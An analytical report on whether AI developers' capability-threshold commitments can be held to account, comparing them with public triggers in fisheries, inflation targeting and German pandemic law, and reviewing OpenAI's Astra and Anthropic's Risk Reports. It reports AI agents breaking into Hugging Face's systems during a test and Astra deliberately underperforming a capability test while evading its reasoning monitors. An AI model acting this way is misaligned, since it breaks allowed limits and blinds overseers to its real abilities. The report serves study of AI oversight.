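# Secret AI capability findings and public triggers: can safety commitments bind when outsiders cannot see whether a threshold was crossed?

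## What is a trigger determination, and which parts of it can be secret?

A trigger rule commits a decision-maker in advance to take a stated action if an indicator reaches a stated level. Fisheries managers use such rules to cut catches when fish stocks fall, and health authorities have used them to bring in restrictions when infections rise. The action is usually painful to take when the time comes, so decision-makers promise it early and write down the condition.

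Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have written rules of this kind for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out cyberattacks unaided. Governments usually publish fish stocks and infection rates, so anyone can check the number against the rule. But an AI developer tests its own model, often before anyone outside the company can use it, then decides what the results mean and how much of them to publish. A trigger rule has several parts, and a developer can hide some while publishing others. Whether outsiders can hold the developer to its rule depends on which parts they can see.

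### The five parts of a trigger rule

Suppose a developer called Larkfield has just trained a model called Heron. Larkfield's written rule is its promise that if one of its models can break into a well-defended company network without human help, it will not release that model, or let more than thirty employees use it, until safeguards against misuse are in place.

The indicator is the measured quantity. In Larkfield's test of Heron, it was the number of mock networks the model took control of, which was 23 out of 40. The testers had decided beforehand that 20 or more would be a warning sign.

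The trigger determination is the decision, by whoever has the authority to make it, about whether Heron has met the trigger. It can require interpreting the test results. Suppose five of the 23 networks had a setup error that made them too easy. Larkfield's safety committee must then decide whether 18 clean break-ins and five doubtful ones show that Heron has the ability described in the rule. The committee's answer is the trigger status, which can be "met", "not met" or "cannot be ruled out".

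If the committee finds that Heron meets the trigger, the required response is to hold back the release and enforce the thirty-person limit. Proof of the response would be something like the access logs, read by someone who would notice if there were more than thirty users.

| Part | If Larkfield makes it public | If Larkfield keeps it secret |
|---|---|---|
| Written rule | The promise is on its website | Only its managers have read the promise |
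| Indicator | Readers get the 23 out of 40 and a description of the networks | Readers learn at most that some testing took place |
| Determination | Larkfield announces the status and the committee's reasons | Nobody outside knows what the committee decided |
| Response | Larkfield announces the delay and the thirty-person limit | Heron just doesn't appear |
| Proof | An auditor publishes a report on the access logs | Outsiders have Larkfield's word |

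Each row can be public or secret independently of the others. Larkfield could publish its rule and announce that Heron meets the trigger, but withhold the test results because attackers could learn from them. It could instead publish the score but not the committee's conclusion, and a reader who knew the rule still couldn't tell how the committee had treated the five faulty networks. It could announce the thirty-person limit but keep the logs secret. The rule can also be secret. Another company might publish hacking scores for every model without publishing any commitment, which would leave readers nothing to compare the scores with.

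Outsiders can sometimes infer one part from another. If Larkfield postpones Heron and cites its rule, everyone can work out the status. Behaviour alone is much weaker evidence. A delay might be due to a chip shortage. A release on schedule could mean that the model fell well short of the trigger, but it could equally mean that a committee saw a result of 23 out of 40 and persuaded itself to record "not met".

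There are also many options between public and secret, called partial disclosure. Larkfield might show the score only to a government agency, or publish a summary with the figures blacked out.

### If-then commitments and safety frameworks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea to the AI industry in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). That policy came from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the idea, explained it to a wider readership as "if-then commitments" in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay release or further development if they aren't ready. Karnofsky thought this form was politically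 attractive because people who think dangerous AI is close and people who think it is decades away can both agree to it, since the second group expects it to require little more than some testing.

A safety framework is the document in which a developer sets out its capability thresholds and the safeguards tied to them. METR counted twelve developers with such a document in December 2025. Nine of the frameworks included capability thresholds, and eight included conditions for halting development.

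Karnofsky's own example of a threshold is fairly exact. A model crosses it if it could coach a malicious person through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction, with a chance of success that might be anything above 10 percent. The person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. Companies have mostly written their thresholds more loosely. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of danger, High and Critical. A model can reach Critical in cybersecurity by developing, without human help, working attacks on previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems". The framework's listed response is to halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its model Astra had reached this level. OpenAI itself judges how many systems count as "many" and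 how hardened they must be.

A threshold that includes numbers can still be hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for models that automate AI research, which can be met in two ways. Either AI progress must run at double the earlier rate, with automation plausibly a substantial cause, or models must be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. An outsider would struggle to measure either, because much of the evidence is about how work gets done inside Anthropic.

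The "then" half of these rules has changed too. Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, as the research organisation GovAI recounts in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it could not commit to following alone. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, expected some people to be upset at the move away from "hard commitments", but pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise the document. OpenAI was also rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).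 Developers can still change a rule after publishing it, but publication lets outsiders notice the change, and they have no comparable check on most of the other parts.

### Who makes the determination

The ideal test of a weapons threshold would be to give novices the model and some equipment and see whether they can build a weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, so developers use easier stand-ins, such as biology exam questions. A model that does badly on an easy test probably lacks the dangerous capability, but a model that does well may or may not have it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document from May 2026, makes the same point. Tests can also underestimate a model, because it may do better with different prompts or more tools, so OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. Someone therefore has to weigh the test results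 and judge whether the model has crossed the threshold.

At OpenAI the process starts with automated tests, each with a preset score that signals the model may have crossed a threshold. Staff compile the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The panel can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper study, such as attack exercises by human experts or laboratory trials. The company's leadership can accept or reject the panel's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. OpenAI describes the determination as a "holistic judgment", so test scores alone don't settle it.

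At Anthropic, internal specialists draft the risk assessment and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then make what Anthropic calls the "ultimate determination". Anthropic promptly informs the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. They have to approve the decision only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that other developers' models pose much of the risk anyway.

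OpenAI and Anthropic each judge whether their own models have crossed a threshold. If they publish only the result, outsiders can't tell how much doubt the company had, and either result can reflect doubt. OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out a crossing, even without direct evidence of one. Anthropic determined in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but added a caveat about how confidently it could rule that out.

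Outsiders may not even know who is doing the work. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI maintained that the team still existed.

Outsiders who try to repeat the tests on a released model would be testing a different version of it. OpenAI's framework calls for tests on a version that almost never refuses a dangerous request, while customers get one that does refuse. If the model is unreleased, outsiders have nothing to test. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised to publish its findings "with each frontier model release", but did not specify what it would publish about a model in internal deployment, meaning one that only its own staff use. Anthropic has gone further and promised a public analysis within 30 days of determining that an internally deployed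 model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already analysed in public, though Anthropic makes that determination itself.

### What the public needs to see, and what a checker needs to see

Two mechanisms might hold a developer to its rule without a court or a regulator. One is audience costs, the penalty a decision-maker suffers when people who heard a promise see it broken. Customers might leave Larkfield, employees might resign, and politicians might stop believing its assurances. They can react this way only if they see the written rule, the determination and the response.

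Outsiders don't need to see the score if they trust the committee, but the committee belongs to Larkfield, the company that made the promise. If Larkfield announces that Heron meets the trigger and then sells it, everyone can see the breach, but if the committee wrongly returns "not met", Larkfield can sell Heron and the public record will look consistent with the promise.

Outside scrutiny is checking by people who do not answer to the decision-maker and can say publicly what they found. Checkers need access to all five parts, above all the indicator and the proof of response, because their job is to test Larkfield's account against the evidence. Their access can be confidential. Only the verdict has to be published, and it can give the public something to react to when the evidence must stay secret. The Carnegie Endowment primer similarly predicted that the long-run success of if-then commitments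 would probably depend on qualified external auditors and on regulation.

The value of such a check depends on which parts it covers. Anthropic has committed to commissioning a third-party review, about once a year, of whether it followed its policy's main procedures. The review does not cover substantive outcomes. A reviewer with that brief at Larkfield could confirm that the committee met and signed the right form without asking whether 23 out of 40 should have counted. Proof of response is also at an early stage. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. It described full safety cases, meaning evidence-based arguments about risk, as something to build towards. If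 outsiders can read documents like these, the documents could show them that a developer had responded as promised.

### The transparency clause agreed at Seoul

The closest thing to a shared promise about disclosure is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 and four more joined later. The signatories agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, to assess whether their models had breached or were close to breaching them, and in the extreme case not to develop or deploy a model at all. A note to the text states that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but does not specify who should be able to do so.

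They also promised to be publicly transparent about how they carry all this out. Read literally, that covers the determination and the response as well as the written rule. There is an exception for disclosure that would raise risk or give away sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". It is unclear whether that qualifier applies to both grounds or only to the commercial one. If it applies only to the commercial one, any increase in risk, however small, would justify silence. Where companies cannot share details publicly, they "should still" share them with trusted actors, including their home governments, "as appropriate". The clause sets no deadline for either kind of disclosure and has no provision for anyone outside the company to decide whether the exception applies.

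The clause also does not distinguish between whether a trigger was met and the evidence for that finding. Publishing the methods Heron used on the mock networks might well help attackers, but publishing only that the trigger was met would help them far less, and that is what the public most needs to know. If Larkfield were a signatory, it could brief its home government on everything, tell the public nothing about Heron, and still claim to have kept its promise.

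## What do published indicators let outsiders do in fisheries, monetary policy and epidemic control?

Outsiders can do much more with a trigger rule when they can see the indicator. The Bank of England, governments that share fish stocks and, for about ten weeks in 2021, Germany's local authorities have all worked with rules based on a figure that another body calculates and publishes. Anyone can do the arithmetic on the day the figure comes out, then watch what the decision-maker does.

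### Fish stocks and catch limits

The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) is an intergovernmental science organisation that estimates the size of fish stocks in the North-East Atlantic. It publishes advice on how many tonnes fleets should catch in the coming year. Governments then negotiate the legal limit, known as the total allowable catch, and may set it above the advice.

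For well-studied stocks, ICES starts from the spawning stock, the total weight of fish old enough to breed. It also calculates FMSY, the rate of fishing that gives the largest catch the stock can sustain in the long run. Even if fleets fished at that rate, the spawning stock would rise and fall from year to year. Stockholm University's *ICES headline advice does not suffice for sustainable fisheries* quotes ICES's definition of the trigger, MSY Btrigger, as the fifth percentile of the spawning stock sizes expected at that rate. A stock fished at FMSY should therefore be below its trigger only about 5 percent of the time.

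While the spawning stock (SSB) is above the trigger, ICES advises fishing at FMSY. Below the trigger, it reduces the fishing rate F in proportion:

F = FMSY × SSB / Btrigger

Suppose FMSY is 0.30, the trigger is 100,000 tonnes and the spawning stock is 60,000 tonnes. The advised rate is then 0.30 × 60,000 / 100,000 = 0.18. F is a continuous rate, so if we ignore natural deaths, 0.30 means that fleets catch about 26 percent of the fish in a year and 0.18 means about 16 percent. The catch falls proportionally more than the rate because fleets take a smaller share of a smaller stock. If they caught only adult fish, the catch would fall from about 26,000 tonnes with the stock at the trigger to about 10,000 tonnes with the stock at 60,000.

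ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14* (2025), the advice for 2026, shows the rule applied to a real stock. ICES put FMSY at 0.191, the trigger at 4,119,337 tonnes and the spawning stock at 2,740,823 tonnes. The rule gives a rate of 0.127, or a catch of 299,010 tonnes. But ICES advised only 174,357 tonnes, 70 percent less than it had advised for 2025, because the stock had also fallen below a lower level, Blim, the smallest spawning stock that has produced plenty of young fish in the past. ICES chose the catch that would give the stock an even chance of getting back above Blim by 2027.

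On 16 December 2025 the UK, Norway, the Faroe Islands and Iceland noted ICES's advice and agreed on a mackerel catch limit of 299,010 tonnes, according to the UK government's *Agreed record of fisheries consultations*. The Scottish Government's *UK, Norway, Faroe Islands and Iceland reach mackerel arrangement* (2025) presented this as a "measurable reduction in fishing pressure". That was true, since ICES expected fleets to catch 755,143 tonnes in 2025. But anyone who read ICES's table of options could also see that the limit was 71 percent above the headline advice, and that it raised the chance of the stock still being below Blim in 2027 from 50 to 57 percent. The four countries' own shares come to about 79 percent of the limit, or 237,600 tonnes, which would exceed the advice even if no other country caught any mackerel.

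The four governments could cite the same table in their defence, because 299,010 tonnes is exactly what the ordinary rule produces without the extra cut for a stock below Blim. Their critics included commercial rivals. Baird Maritime's *Europeche slams new EU mackerel agreement for rewarding overfishing* reports that the EU fishing industry, whose own governments were following the lower figure, urged the EU to act against "institutionalised overfishing".

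Carpenter, Kleinjans and colleagues (2016) made the same comparison on a larger scale in *Landing the blame*. They collected about 3,000 EU catch limits from 2001 to 2015 and could match roughly half of them to ICES advice. On average, ministers set limits 20 percent, or 471,490 tonnes a year, above the advice. Limits below the advice counted as zero excess, so they did not offset limits above it. The excess fell from 33 percent in 2001 to 7 percent in 2015, but about seven in ten limits exceeded the advice throughout the period.

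The comparison was possible only because ICES publishes its advice and the EU publishes its limits, and it was harder where information was unpublished. ICES and the EU divide the sea into different areas. Carpenter and colleagues asked the European Commission how it converts advice for one set of areas into limits for the other, but got no explanation, so they assumed an equal split where an ICES area covered several EU ones. They reconstructed some agreements with non-EU countries from news articles. They could calculate that Spain and Portugal ended up furthest above the advice in percentage terms (37 percent each) and Denmark and the UK in tonnes. But because ministers negotiate behind closed doors, they could only infer that these governments had pushed for higher limits.

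Others have continued to compare catch limits with scientific advice. LSE's *Progress on overfishing is at risk* (2016) ranked Ireland and Spain highest for the 2016 limits, at 26 and 24 percent above the advice. Gilmour and Bell (2026), in *Assessing the sustainability of fisheries catch limits negotiated by the UK*, found that 31 of 79 limits for 2026 were in line with the advice, down from 36 the year before. They work for Cefas, a UK government science agency, so in effect the government commissions an annual assessment of its own negotiations. Their test is stricter than a simple comparison, because a limit can fail if international catches from the same stock have repeatedly exceeded the advice. The European Commission's *Fisheries ministers agree fishing opportunities* (2025) reports a much higher share in line with the advice, 81 percent, but only for Atlantic stocks that the EU manages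 alone. Negotiating with other countries probably explains some of the gap, since Carpenter and colleagues found a larger excess, 24 percent against 19, where non-EU countries held a big share of the stock.

The pollack limits for 2026 show how much outsiders can learn from published documents. ICES advised that total removals that year, including fish caught by recreational anglers, should be no more than 3,310 tonnes. Negotiators set aside 993 tonnes for anglers and gave commercial fleets the remaining 2,317. But anglers had recently been taking about 1,559 tonnes a year, so the limits fit the advice only if anglers cut their catch by more than a third. Gilmour and Bell found no evidence that the planned controls would achieve that, so they scored the limits as fails.

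The share of European fish stocks that were overfished fell from 67.5 percent in 2003 to 31 percent in 2024, according to a Council of the EU document. Ministers came to follow ICES's advice more closely, but publication alone can't explain why, because ICES was already publishing its advice in 2001, when ministers exceeded it by a third. The EU also changed its law in 2002 and 2013, the second time setting 2020 as the final deadline for sustainable fishing, and the advice may have become easier to follow as stocks recovered.

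### Inflation and the governor's letter

The UK government sets the Bank of England a target of 2 percent inflation. Since 1997, the Bank's governor has had to write an open letter to the Chancellor, the UK finance minister, if inflation moves more than one percentage point above or below the target. HM Treasury's *HMT open letters* describes the version of the rule set in October 2026, under which the governor must explain why inflation moved away from the target, what the Bank is doing about it, how long inflation should take to return and what trade-off the Bank has made between inflation and output. The Bank publishes the letter with the minutes of the next meeting of its interest-rate committee. The governor has to write again if inflation is still more than a point off target three months later.

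The Office for National Statistics, which is separate from the Bank, measures consumer prices and publishes the inflation figure. In February 2026 inflation was 3.0 percent, exactly one point above target, which was not quite enough to require a letter. On 22 April the office published a figure of 3.3 percent for March. Anyone who knew the rule could then tell that a letter was due, and the governor sent it on 30 April (Bailey, 2026).

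Bailey mainly blamed the conflict in the Middle East, which had pushed the price of petrol from 130 pence a litre in February to around 157 in April. He also reported that prices for services had risen 4.5 percent in a year and that March inflation was 0.3 points higher than the Bank had forecast in February. The committee left its interest rate at 3.75 percent. This did not breach the rule, which requires an explanation but leaves the choice of policy to the committee.

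The letter still gives outsiders a forecast to hold the Bank to. Bailey forecast inflation of 3.3 percent in the third quarter and somewhat more in the fourth. In November, Euronews' *UK inflation rises to 3.6% as petrol and diesel prices climb* (2026) reported the latest official figure, which readers could compare with his forecast. This accountability is modest, but the Bank can't avoid writing a letter by deciding that inflation is really lower than the official figure, in the way that Larkfield's committee could discount a worrying test score.

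### Germany's emergency brake

In early 2021, Chancellor Angela Merkel and the leaders of Germany's sixteen states agreed on coronavirus restrictions, which the states were responsible for carrying out. Medical Xpress (2021) reported that many state leaders then failed to impose shutdowns they had agreed to, or interpreted the rules broadly. Infection figures were public, so people could see both the numbers and the states' inaction. Parliament responded by writing the infection trigger for restrictions into federal law.

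The figure was the seven-day incidence, the number of new infections per 100,000 inhabitants over the past week. The Robert Koch Institute, the federal public health agency, published it for every district. Under the statute, translated in Ramstein Air Base's *Law on the Prevention and Control of Infectious Diseases in Humans* (2021), if a district's published incidence was above 100 on three consecutive days, restrictions took effect there two days later, including limits on private gatherings and a night-time curfew. A district with figures of 104 on Monday, 112 on Tuesday and 101 on Wednesday would be under restrictions from Friday.

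The wording tied the restrictions to the published figure, so a mayor who privately believed the true rate was lower could not override it. The German Federal Ministry of Health's *FAQ on the new Protection against Infections Act* (2021) confirms that the institute's figures were decisive and that local authorities had to publish which rules applied in their area. The law came into force on 23 April, and the first restrictions took effect the next day. Around then, the institute's dashboard showed about 351 districts and cities above 100, according to IamExpat's *New "emergency brake" corona restrictions apply from Saturday in Germany*. A resident could look up the local figure, count three days and know what the authorities had to announce.

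Incidence figures were public both before and after April, but state leaders lost their discretion over whether to act on them. The German case is therefore evidence that publication alone had been too weak. It can't show how well the law would have worked without publication, because the figures were public throughout.

The brake was also temporary and could last until 30 June 2021 at the latest, according to a paper from the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, the city's parliament. That November the national incidence passed 200 for the first time, Carter reports in *Germany records highest COVID incidence rate since beginning of pandemic*. This was twice the old threshold, but because the law had expired, it triggered no automatic measures.

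### Overrides, revisions and private data

Published scientific advice lets outsiders see when governments exceed it, but doesn't stop them. For 2018, ICES advised a mackerel catch of no more than 550,948 tonnes. The fishing countries declared quotas totalling about 998,000 tonnes, and their fleets caught 1,023,779. Since 2010, catches have exceeded the advice by 39 percent on average. Each government can see the overfishing, but also knows that if it alone holds back, the others can go on taking too much.

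Outsiders did impose a penalty in 2019, when the Marine Stewardship Council, which certifies seafood as sustainable, withdrew its label from the region's mackerel, as World Fishing reported. Catches were above a million tonnes in each of the next four years. Losing the label did not bring them down to the advised level, though they might have been higher if the fishery had kept it.

Revisions make it harder to judge old decisions. In 2025 ICES changed its assumptions about how many mackerel die of natural causes, which raised both its estimate of the stock and the trigger. ICES warns readers not to compare old stock estimates with the new trigger. A fair check uses the advice ministers had at the time, as Gilmour and Bell do when they score the limits. Forecasts add more uncertainty. ICES had to assume the numbers of two- and three-year-old fish, which make up more than 40 percent of the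 mackerel spawning stock it expects in 2027.

A small error does more damage when a rule has a sharp cut-off. HM Treasury (2025) acknowledged that the published inflation figure for April 2025, 3.5 percent, was 0.1 points too high because of faulty data on vehicle tax. A letter was due either way, but if the correct figure had been 3.0 percent, the same error would have triggered one that the rule did not require. In the proportional part of ICES's rule, a 1 percent error in the stock estimate changes the advised fishing rate by only 1 percent.

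The raw data often stay private even when the indicator is public. ICES publishes mackerel catches by country and sea area, but governments generally treat individual vessels' catch records as confidential, so an outsider can't trace a national total back to the boats. This matters because skippers who have used up their quota have a reason to under-report. ICES suspects considerable under-reporting of mackerel before 2000 and gives those years' catches very little weight. Even for 2005, its estimate differed from the officially reported landings by 66,022 tonnes, about 12 percent of the total catch.

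### Published and independently measured indicators

ICES deals with doubtful catch reports by using measurements that don't rely on data from the fishing industry. Scientists estimate how many fish there are from a survey of mackerel eggs, held every three years since 1992, and from research surveys at sea and electronic tags. Publishing the catch reports more widely would not have made them more reliable.

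Publication lets outsiders compare the indicator with the rule, and independent measurement gives them a reason to trust the indicator. If the Bank of England calculated inflation and published the result every month, anyone could still check whether a letter was due, but the Bank would have a reason to report 3.1 percent as 3.0 to avoid the letter. If the statistics office calculated inflation but sent the figure only to the Bank, the figure would be reliable, but the public could not tell whether a letter was due.

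| | The decision-maker measures | An independent body measures |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Readers can apply the rule but must trust the decision-maker's figure | Readers can apply the rule and have good reason to trust the figure, as with UK inflation |
| Confidential | Outsiders can check nothing | Only people with access can apply the rule, as with bank ratings and the monitoring of clinical trials |

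Many indicators are partly independent. The Robert Koch Institute calculated Germany's incidence figures, but it relied on health authorities to report infections. A district just above 100 could in principle have lowered its figure by testing fewer people, and outsiders could not have told from the figure alone why it had dropped.

Larkfield could move into the top left of the table by publishing Heron's score, which would let readers compare it with the warning level. But Larkfield built the mock networks, ran the test and chose that level, so readers would still have to trust Larkfield that a different test would not have given a much higher score.

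## What have AI developers disclosed about their thresholds, and what have they kept back?

OpenAI and Anthropic have each told the public that one of their models had crossed a capability threshold, or might have. Outsiders have usually learned fairly quickly whether the developer thinks a threshold was crossed, but they have seen only part of the evidence and have had almost no way to confirm that the developer responded as promised.

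### OpenAI's Astra

On the evening of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It disclosed this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model can reach Critical by exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems, or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack when given only a goal. OpenAI had rated no earlier model above High. It formally designated Astra Critical on 1 September and released it two days later.

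| | 7 August | 1 September | 3 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Cannot be ruled out | Met | Met |
| Evidence | A mention of internal tests and expert opinion, without scores | A perfect score on an existing benchmark, a comparison on a private one, and accounts of attacks in expert-led tests | A safety summary that links to the system card, OpenAI's technical report on the model |
| Response | Pauses in some internal work, tighter security, monitoring of all Astra's work as an agent | An account of the delays, and a plan to limit access to the most advanced cyber abilities | Release, with monitoring whenever outside users have Astra use tools |

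On 7 August, outsiders had to take the threshold status of OpenAI's Astra model on trust, though the finding at least went against the company's interests. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until the company had the right safeguards. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

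The evidence from 1 September was more substantial. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a private version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. All were in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by human experts, it broke out of a browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer itself. In a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary account to full control.

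Outsiders could check little of this. The published benchmark results came from a version of Astra with special access for defensive security work, which ordinary customers don't get. OpenAI did not release its private benchmark or name the browser and operating system in the expert tests. The best outside evidence was probably the two new V8 flaws, which OpenAI was reporting to V8's maintainers. The maintainers could confirm that the flaws were real, but not that Astra had found them without human help, as the threshold requires. The threshold also requires success against "many" systems, and OpenAI described only a few.

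These gaps would matter more if OpenAI had announced that the threshold was not met. If OpenAI was wrong about Astra, it applied strict safeguards to a model that didn't need them. OpenAI's response is more worrying, because its rule at Critical is to halt development until it has specified safeguards.

OpenAI did pause some training, but partly because its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July. After the break-in, OpenAI stopped certain frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. It held back larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted the main one on 28 August, four days before it announced the Critical designation. OpenAI says the new security requirements were in place by then, which would be consistent with its rule. But outsiders can't check that, or tell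 how much of the pause was required by the threshold and how much was a response to the break-in.

Outsiders also had limited means of judging the safeguards. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of tests that try to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it left the details of those tests to the system card. Whether this large improvement is enough depends on the other layers of protection.

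At release, OpenAI published some unflattering findings about Astra. It acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read for signs of misbehaviour. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a capability test without being detected. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions. Still, if a model can hide an ability from its developer, a low score is weaker evidence that the model has not met a threshold, both for the developer and for anyone who later reads the score.

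### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic had made a similar precautionary announcement in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The company could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. It therefore applied its stricter protections, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), without determining that the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic disclosed both this uncertainty and the added protections on the day of release.

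According to Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), the protections include classifiers, which are programs that screen conversations as they happen and block dangerous exchanges. Staff also vet any user who gets an exemption, outside researchers earn rewards for finding ways around the classifiers, and security controls guard the model against theft.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, for the first eleven months the classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms where Anthropic collects human feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting intended only for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging. Outside vendors had vetted the users, and Anthropic now thinks that before April 2026 a malicious person could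 probably have got a job at one of these vendors.

After finding the gap, Anthropic used another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to check everything people had typed during those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from exercises in which testers deliberately tried to get dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clear misuse.

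No outsider could have caught this by reading Anthropic's announcements, and Anthropic had missed it too. In its February report, the company rated the risk from ordinary chemical and biological weapons very low without considering the feedback platforms. In August it raised that rating to low and acknowledged that other similar problems had become more likely.

An outsider did help expose a second lapse. In April 2026, a tip led Anthropic to a few contractors who had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could access Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it.

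### The Risk Reports

Anthropic disclosed these failures because its policy now requires periodic Risk Reports on all its models, including any that only its staff use. The first, in February, rated four threats. Anthropic judged the risk from automated research to be very low, and the risks from sabotage by its models and from known types of weapons to be very low but not negligible. It rated the risk from novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty. It blacked out an entire appendix, including its title, and redacted other passages. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research.

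Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026) for August, published on the 14th, discloses an unreleased model called Model 2. It is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, the strongest model Anthropic had released at the time. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* quotes the company as saying that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release. But Anthropic's staff use Model 2 heavily for coding and generating data, so withholding it from customers does little about the threat Anthropic associates most closely with internal use, that models might speed up or interfere with AI research.

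Anthropic has published some evidence about that threat. *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故* (吕, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, gives scores on 449 real research problems that Anthropic's staff had faced. Model 2 solved 62.8 percent, against 54.8 percent for Mythos Preview and 50.3 percent for the newer Mythos 5. Anthropic estimates that a system able to replace its technical staff would score at least 85 percent. Readers can compare 62.8 with 85, but the problems are private, the model is unreleased and the estimate of 85 is Anthropic's own. The drop from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 also suggests that the test doesn't track general capability very closely.

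Other tests have stopped being useful. Anthropic's most concrete ones are saturated, meaning models already do so well on them that further improvement no longer shows up in the scores. Anthropic admitted that this made it less confident about Model 2 than it had been in earlier assessments. In February it had similarly described its assessments of automated research as "more subjective than we would like". Because of saturation, outsiders would also learn less about whether a model had crossed the threshold, even if every score were published.

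The August report describes the situation on 15 July, a month before publication, so it leaves out Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released after that date. The delay was longer for an earlier pilot report (Anthropic, 2025), which relied mainly on evidence up to 20 August and was finished in late October. But a month is still long enough for a developer to train a new model and start using it. Anthropic doesn't seem to have applied the July date strictly, though. It raised its rating of misalignment risk, the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions, from very low to low. It attributed the change to recent disclosures about incidents in cybersecurity tests, and its own disclosures of that kind came on 30 July.

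Anthropic also redacted the whole account of one incident. Outsiders know that it matters because Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 review a draft of the misalignment section, which took the model 24 minutes with access to internal messages, documents and code. According to The Next Web, the model wrote that the incident was among the most informative about the models' alignment and that Anthropic could have published a more abstract version. Anthropic published this criticism and two others and called them fair, but kept the redaction. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) later assessed the section from the internal version of the report.

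People disagree about why Anthropic reveals so much. 吕 points out that the August report appeared shortly before the company's expected stock market listing, and reads its warnings as a way of advertising how powerful the models are. That might explain why Anthropic disclosed Model 2, but disclosing that bioweapon filters were missing for eleven months seems unlikely to impress investors. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, had expected mistakes at least as bad but had not expected Anthropic to reveal them all. He approves only on the assumption that Anthropic hasn't left out the worst ones.

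### Thresholds that moved

Anthropic changed two of its thresholds between the February and August reports. The change to the novel weapons threshold, on 26 May, probably affected the result. That threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" the people concerned, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for the experts such a project needs. To cross it, a model would have to do work for which a well-funded team would otherwise need to hire one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in the world.

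In February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet give well-resourced groups any uplift, meaning extra ability to make such weapons. By August, it thought its models might give the relevant groups significant uplift, but determined that they did not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, Anthropic would have found it hard to avoid a finding of at least "cannot be ruled out". That finding would have had consequences, because Anthropic plans to extend protections as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses once a model crosses this threshold.

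Anthropic said it changed the wording to more closely match the threat it is concerned about, and the new wording may well do that. A model that can substitute for an expert is a more specific danger than one that gives significant help, which a good search engine could also do. Outsiders can compare the two wordings, but they can't see what Anthropic's staff knew in May about how close the newest models were to the old threshold.

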